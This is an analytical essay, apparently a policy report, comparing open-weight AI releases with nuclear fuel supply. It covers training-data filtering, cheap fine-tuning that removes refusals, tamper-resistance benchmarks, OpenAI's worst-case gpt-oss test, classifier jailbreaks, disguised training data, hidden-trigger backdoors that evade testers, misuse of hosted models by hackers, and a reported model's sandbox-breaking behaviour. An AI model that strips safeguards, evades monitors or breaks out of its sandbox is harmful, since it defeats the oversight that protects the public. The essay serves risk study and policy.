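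Governments have not generally treated open release as the riskier choice. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If so, the review skips the releases that most need checking beforehand.

### How long does secrecy withhold a capability?

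A company can keep its own weights secret, but it cannot stop another company from training a similar model and publishing it. Secrecy can therefore limit access to the model's capabilities only until another company does this.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

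Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025. It estimated the lag at four months for the first months of 2026, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more here than general ability. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open model at hacking, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months, using a newer open model and different tests.

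Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted online, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rankings also varied. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), one independent index placed it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at its launch. Agent Arena, however, ranked it 13th overall.

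On these figures, perfect secrecy would keep a capability from the public for between two and ten months after a closed model first offered it. Raschka notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier with private models, so the best unreleased models could be further ahead. Even so, the delay is much shorter than the roughly eighteen years Pakistan needed to build a bomb.

Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI regards it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without the same protections. The lag would grow if Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon stopped publishing their best weights, though states that could train or steal such models would not have to wait.

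### The case for publishing weights

Open weights free users from depending on a supplier. According to AISI, organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Unlike a buyer of reactor fuel, a hospital or small country that has downloaded a model does not have to worry that its supplier will cut it off, because the developer cannot take the model back.

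Open models are often cheaper too. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not always get as far. Access to weights also helps safety researchers, including some at AISI, study how models work inside.

Both attackers and defenders can use open models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging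 Face has skilled engineers and could respond quickly, so its experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage.

The case for withholding a model is also weaker when equally capable models are already public. The first release to make a dangerous capability freely available matters most. Most models are not the first to do anything dangerous, so the benefits of publishing them probably outweigh the small added risk.

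Even Amodei (2026), who heads a company that sells closed models, accepts much of this. *Our position on open-weights models* calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. That condition is hard to apply because, before publishing, a developer has to judge both what the model can do and what strangers could later train it to do, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

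## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model that is shared?

Developers can keep specialised facts, such as details about dangerous viruses, out of a model by removing the relevant documents from its training data, with little loss of other knowledge. But a recipient who has those documents may be able to put the facts back with about $100 of computing time. Removing documents has also worked much less well for limiting a model's hacking ability, which depends more on general coding skill than on particular facts.

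If filtering the training data reliably kept a model from learning dangerous knowledge, its developer could let anyone download it. Suppliers can similarly ship reactor fuel because it contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb. But the model would be safe only while its holder couldn't teach it what was left out, just as the denatured fuel that American planners proposed in 1946 would have been safe only while its holder couldn't reverse the denaturing.

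### How a developer filters training data

The developer first has to choose a subject narrow enough to remove, because taking out all of biology would ruin the model for medicine. The developer then collects examples of dangerous documents and of harmless ones on nearby subjects, and uses them to build a classifier, a program that scores every document in the training data. Finally, the developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also discards more harmless text.

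Other documents can replace those removed, ideally ones on related subjects so that the training data still includes enough science. The developer then trains the model from scratch and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did all this for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons.

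The team used a language model to help draw up a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on these subjects. They flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. This caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but in the more varied of two tests, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. A classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. Using both stages throughout would have added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

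The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the strong filter removed every suspect document. For a third, the weak filter removed the same documents in the main phase of training, but in a short final phase it removed only those that the classifier confirmed.

### What the filtered models knew

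Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. The team therefore separated out 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
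| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Random guessing scores 25 percent, so on the remaining questions the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. In another version of the test, the team left the list of options out of the prompt and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

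The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it had never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model adds little. This answer is reasonable for a simple fact but weaker for a technical paper that the person couldn't understand without the model's help.

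### Putting the knowledge back

The team also attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on papers about the missing subjects, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text originally used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100. By comparison, a country that wants to turn reactor fuel into bomb material still needs an enrichment plant.

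O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think obtaining good data would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise. The papers in their fine-tuning set came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so much of the expense may be in knowing which papers to select. Once someone has made such a collection, others can copy it for almost nothing.

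### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. It would be more convenient than filtering because a developer wouldn't have to train a new model. In one method, RMU, the developer trains the model to turn its internal response to dangerous text into noise while preserving its response to other text. Circuit breaking similarly redirects the model's internal processing of dangerous material.

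In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the model. It also made the model worse at using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which a customer might do with no bad intentions. The same training did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

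This is probably because unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place and teaches the model to suppress it, so further training can undo the suppression without reteaching the facts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant paper in the prompt.

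### Medicine and viral proteins

AI companies already filter some of their training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Rathi and Radford (2026) have since published more detailed research in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. An earlier team at Anthropic, where Rathi works, had found document filtering effective against knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

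Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents from the training data with hiding only the medical words and phrases in them. With the phrases hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents dropped, the fraction was about 1/30. Hiding phrases also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than dropping documents did.

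Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than these. The results on durability were less consistent. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after hiding phrases as it did after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after dropping documents. *Deep Ignorance* found a much wider gap between document filtering and the methods used after training.

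Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins as a chatbot learns from text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, and that of ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins.

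The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the 3-billion-parameter model for $47 to $79 of computing time. Smaller models cost less to restore, so the price might become an obstacle for much larger ones, although most of the data an attacker would need is public.

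Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge more expensive to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $100 attack would cost $2,000. That might put off a curious amateur but not a determined group.

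### The test on Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and competes with the best closed models at coding, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

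Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81 percent. The previous model, K3, had succeeded on 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, had found K3 better at hacking than any open model available in June.

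The released model therefore failed twice as often as the uncut version but kept five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so if the cuts were meant to make it bad at hacking, they did not work.

Moonshot's stated aim was the narrower one of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The cuts did better by that standard. The uncut Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7 percent on the same test, but the released version did not. Moonshot also ranked the released model below closed models that had been public for at least three months. This policy limits how much any single release adds to the danger, but the level it permits rises whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking.

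### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Without the few papers that report how a particular mutation changed a virus, a model can't easily work out the result from general biology. Filtering has been less successful against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, neither of which requires precise knowledge.

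Hacking requires some specialised knowledge, but much of the work is ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, write its own code and correct it until it works. Programmers do all of this when they fix bugs. Removing every document about hacking from the training data would still leave millions of examples of these skills.

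Moonshot's test also gave the model the facts that mattered most, through the source code and a hint. The *Deep Ignorance* models did well under similar conditions despite filtering. A hacker would often have the source code too, since it is public for many important programs.

The protein experiments mostly support the distinction. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families and kept others, the models did not readily transfer what they had learned from one family to another. But training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting mutations in viral proteins.

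Moonshot's result may also make hacking knowledge look harder to remove than it is. Its model started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the filtered-out documents. A fairer comparison would train one large model from scratch with both subjects filtered out of its data.

### People who need the missing knowledge

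Most users would never notice that a model lacked detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but vaccine researchers would. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users access to a database of the withheld material, since models trained without such material can still use it when it is in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can delete those parameters before release and keep a complete version for trusted users, without training two models.

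Users are harder to divide this way for hacking, because almost every organisation that runs software has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in it. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old code that rarely gets a security review. To reduce the 81 percent much further, a developer would probably have to weaken the model's general coding ability, which is one of the main reasons people want it.

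## Can a recipient strip the safeguards from a shared model?

Someone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its trained refusals, often in minutes and for tens of dollars or less. The nuclear parallel is reprocessing, since spent fuel already contains plutonium when it leaves the reactor and a reprocessing plant only separates it from the waste. A shared model may likewise already have a dangerous ability that only its refusal training blocks, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Suppliers can withhold reprocessing plants from most of their customers, but nobody can stop a person who has downloaded a model from fine-tuning it.

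### Releasing an ability and adding one

In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing a model's refusals, so that it uses abilities it already has, and training it to be more skilled in a dangerous field. A recipient could do either.

Removing refusals is the only change that closely resembles reprocessing. Training a model in new skills is more like creating plutonium by putting uranium into a reactor. This training requires suitable data, which may be hard to get. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed such training because they had never learned the dangerous facts.

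Some developers also publish a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. But anyone running the model can easily disable it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so only protections inside the weights can slow a determined user down.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that it takes little to remove a model's refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's computers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

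Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction, including ones not among the examples. This undid safety training that had used thousands or even millions of examples.

Harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. A company that fine-tuned a model to tutor schoolchildren could therefore make it less safe without noticing. This has no equivalent in reprocessing, where operators separate plutonium deliberately.

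### Training a model to resist

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they train the model so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail or take much longer. They commonly simulate such attempts during training and adjust the model until the attempts stop working.

Researchers who propose these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When others tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples can undo current methods in minutes. One likely reason the methods do worse in outside tests is that developers train their models against a narrow range of attacks, and a model that resists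 one kind may fail against another.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, in nine ways. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They set this limit because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker.

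They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. The table compares one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with versions protected by CRL and TAR, the two defences that showed any benefit.

| Version | Harmfulness after the worst attack | Knowledge score before any attack |
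|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR made the attacks somewhat less effective, but it also ruined the model for ordinary use. Some of the drop in the model's knowledge score came from failing to follow the test's answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues shortened the fine-tuning to at most 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts, even though it doesn't stop serious ones.

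Most of the models in this comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The team also tried two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, and found them about as easy to attack. The team did not test models trained on filtered data, which resist fine-tuning for much longer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs to know how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI investigated this in 2025 before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker who had good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

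They first removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model at the High level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

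In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but often only by a small margin. On other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using a browser.

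Training the model for hacking improved its scores by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model still scored below o3, and none of the models could complete the attacks on simulated networks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

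Three weaknesses in the study could have made the model look safer than it was: OpenAI was testing its own product, its training data for hacking included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and it did not try to restore the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. On the other hand, the team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already public.

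The results showed that gpt-oss's safeguards failed completely, but the release was defensible because the underlying model was not dangerous enough to rule it out. That will not be true of every open model. The comparison with o3 is also already dated, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as o3's retirement date. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

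Few developers seem to test for this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. The UK AI Security Institute calls such tests a "crucial step" for open releases. They took OpenAI's researchers some effort, but any company that can train a leading model has the resources to run them.

### What stands in the way

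Reprocessing requires a heavily shielded chemical plant, which can be detected by the krypton-85 it releases, while fine-tuning can require very little equipment. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, restoring the missing ability to the largest model took the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip. At about 1 kilowatt, that is at most 20 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a day.

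Larger models take more chips to fine-tune. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 H100s to hold its compressed form in memory, and fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. But many companies rent that many chips for harmless work. The provider would have to examine a customer's data to tell whether the customer was removing safeguards, and a customer with its own chips would avoid that check.

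Stripping safeguards also takes skill, but this barrier is shrinking. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering work. An attacker who can't fine-tune a model may soon be able to ask another model to do it.

Once one person has stripped the safeguards from a model, others can copy it, whereas a reprocessing plant has to treat more fuel for each additional kilogram of plutonium. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Many users who want a model without refusals therefore don't need to do any fine-tuning, though the count doesn't measure how capable these models are.

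### A spent fuel standard for models

An AI version of the spent fuel standard for surplus weapons plutonium could require that unlocking a dangerous ability in a shared model cost about as much as building that ability from scratch. The forum essay points out that stronger protection would be wasted, because an attacker would train a new model instead.

Present methods fall far short of this. Filtering the training data is the most durable protection available, and some developers have cited it as a reason why they can safely publish weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Yet restoring the ability of the largest protein model took between 14 and 24 × 10^18 operations. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the original training, with 3 billion parameters and 315 billion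 tokens, took about:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) = 5.7 × 10^21 operations

Undoing the protection therefore took less than 0.5 percent of the computation used for the training, or $47 to $79 compared with about $19,000 at the same chip prices. The gap is far wider for trained refusals.

Larger models cost more to restore, but they are no closer to the standard. Going from 650 million parameters to 3 billion multiplied the cost of recovery by three to six and the cost of training by 4.6, so the ratio between the two stayed about the same. Nobody has tested recovery on a model with a trillion parameters, but if the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring one would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000, which would stop most amateurs but few companies or governments.

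The standard also gets weaker every year, because training a model from scratch keeps getting cheaper. The forum essay uses estimates from Epoch AI that better chips divide the cost by 1.4 each year and better algorithms divide it by another 3, or 4.2 in all. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, cost about $10 million to train. An equivalent would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years at that rate, or in almost 14 years if only chips improved.

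Suppose a developer wants removing a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years, by which time other defences might be ready. If the cost falls by the same factor each year, removal today would have to cost $10,000 multiplied by the cube of that factor. The essay puts the current cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at about $200, somewhat above the estimate by Maiwald and colleagues.

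| Annual fall in cost | Removal cost needed today | Multiple of the present $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (chips only) | $27,000 | about 140 |
| 4.2 times (chips and algorithms) | $740,000 | about 3,700 |

Even a safeguard that met this target might not stop the most dangerous people. The essay concedes that anyone who could afford to make a biological weapon in a laboratory would probably not be deterred by a $10,000 computing bill.

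A less demanding standard would be closer to the original one, whose benchmark was the spent fuel already in storage. A developer could publish a model if dangerous help was no easier to get from it than from models already public. OpenAI used much the same reasoning for gpt-oss, and on most of its biology tests an existing open model scored about as well as the version it released. But each release raises the benchmark for the next, as it does under Moonshot's policy for Kimi. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of slightly better releases could together reach a dangerous level, so developers also need to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

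### Fine-tuning on the developer's computers

A developer can offer fine-tuning without sharing the weights. The customer uploads training data, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result over the internet. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes this arrangement, which OpenAI and Anthropic have offered.

Fine-tuning a model on its developer's computers is the closest thing in AI to reprocessing under inspection. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant measure what goes in and what comes out, and a developer can similarly screen the customer's data before training and test the model afterwards. Inspectors can't stop a government from seizing its own plutonium, but the developer can switch off the altered model, which never leaves the developer's computers.

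This control also makes more defences possible. Hossain and colleagues note that defences applied during or after fine-tuning work only if someone controls the whole process, so they can protect hosted models but not downloaded ones. *DataShield* (2026) tests a way to find the risky parts of a customer's data and leave them out of the training, which makes the model slightly less useful. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that judging the data word by word, instead of throwing out whole examples, made the resulting models safer and more useful. *Safety at One Shot* proposes repairing a model after training with a single example. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who invented the methods, and tamper-resistant training also looked better before outsiders tested it.

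Screening, like measurement at a reprocessing plant, can give a clean result even when something has got through. In 2023 Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that contained nothing openly harmful but still made both of their models comply with almost any harmful instruction. They predicted a "cat-mouse game" between people who screen data and people who disguise it. Casper and colleagues still list detecting disguised data as an unsolved problem. Testing the finished model is another check, but an attacker may train a model to behave well until it receives a hidden signal, which testers could easily miss.

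Fine-tuning on a developer's computers roughly passes both tests for a separable step. An attacker who can't get the weights needs it to change the model, and many customers can do without it. OpenAI, for example, recommends newer models without fine-tuning as replacements for several fine-tuned models it is retiring.

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and in July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their existing models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI does not give safety as a reason. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a discussion on the company's forum, one customer guessed that it wanted to save money. Customers who want a model trained on their own data may switch to open-weight models,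 whose developers do not screen that data or test the result.

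## Can AI services be supplied while the model is withheld?

AI companies already supply services without handing over the model. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. Hosted access is the closest thing in AI to selling reactor fuel without the enrichment plant, and it gives the developer far more control than publishing the weights would. But some answers are dangerous in themselves, and a rival that collects enough answers can use them to train its own model.

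### What the developer can still do after release

A developer that keeps the weights can change its safeguards at any time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering. Amazon researchers soon found a way around them and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Moonshot could not make a similar change to copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

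The developer can also relax safeguards that are too strict. At first, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent in August but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

Hosting also lets the developer watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' requests and answers for 30 days by default, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Businesses with confidential data dislike this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some customers can use the model without retention, which leaves a gap in the monitoring.

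### One model for two groups of customers

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model, sold at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

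Fable's classifiers block most biology research, the writing of code that exploits software flaws, and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. An older model answers the blocked requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Most customers rarely notice the safeguards, which were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions even in Fable's more cautious first version.

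The nuclear suppliers distinguished between technologies, and an inspector can tell a load of reactor fuel from a centrifuge plant. Anthropic distinguishes between users and between uses of a single model. Turning Fable into Mythos takes only a change in the software around the model, which only Anthropic can make, whereas turning uranium enriched to 4 percent into enough material for one bomb takes about 1,800 separative work units (SWU).

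Anthropic has to judge users because it often can't tell whether a request is dangerous from the request alone. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may ask the same question about the same program. The classifiers therefore block many requests that are probably harmless, a precaution that Anthropic calls a safety margin. The verification programmes let legitimate users avoid these blocks. They cover Mythos and also the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, on which vetted security teams get reduced safeguards, as SecurityWeek reported.

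Nuclear suppliers judge their buyers too, but they deal with a few governments over sales that take years. An AI company has to judge a huge number of customers, often knowing little about them. Approved customers can also have their credentials stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with it. That case did not involve Mythos, but a key stolen from an approved Mythos customer could be much more useful to a thief.

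Anthropic also gives business customers outside the verification programme narrower access to Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This resembles black-box enrichment, in which the buyer gets the plant's output but not the technology. Claude Security limits what customers can ask the model to do, but a list of unfixed flaws in widely used software would still help an attacker.

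AI companies' choices of customer affect whole industries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Suppliers of enrichment plants have published criteria that governments agreed on, whereas an AI company sets its own criteria and also earns money from the applicants it approves.

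### Answers that are already harmful

A buyer of reactor fuel still needs an enrichment plant to make a bomb, but a model's answer can be harmful without further processing. If a model writes working attack code, the customer can use it immediately. A model working as an agent can also carry out parts of the attack itself.

Anthropic's misuse report describes a hacking group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian espionage. The group used Claude to set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems, and rewrite its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group did all this without having the model's weights. Anthropic stopped the operation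 but could not undo the thefts.

The hackers in the report used older or less capable Claude models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking through Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging but not yet strong evidence that the safeguards work. The report covers activity up to August 2026, when Fable had been available for less than three months, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices.

Biology fits the comparison with fuel better, because instructions are of little use to someone without laboratory skills. But models are starting to supply some of those skills. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help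 someone design a dangerous virus, which is one reason Anthropic made Fable's first biology safeguards so broad.

Withholding the weights therefore does not meet the first condition for a separable step, that the dangerous use must need what the supplier keeps. A buyer of reactor fuel cannot enrich it from 4 percent to 90 percent without an enrichment plant, but for an AI service the classifiers have to provide the protection. They seem to be good but not perfect. Before Fable 5's release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

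### Training a rival on the answers

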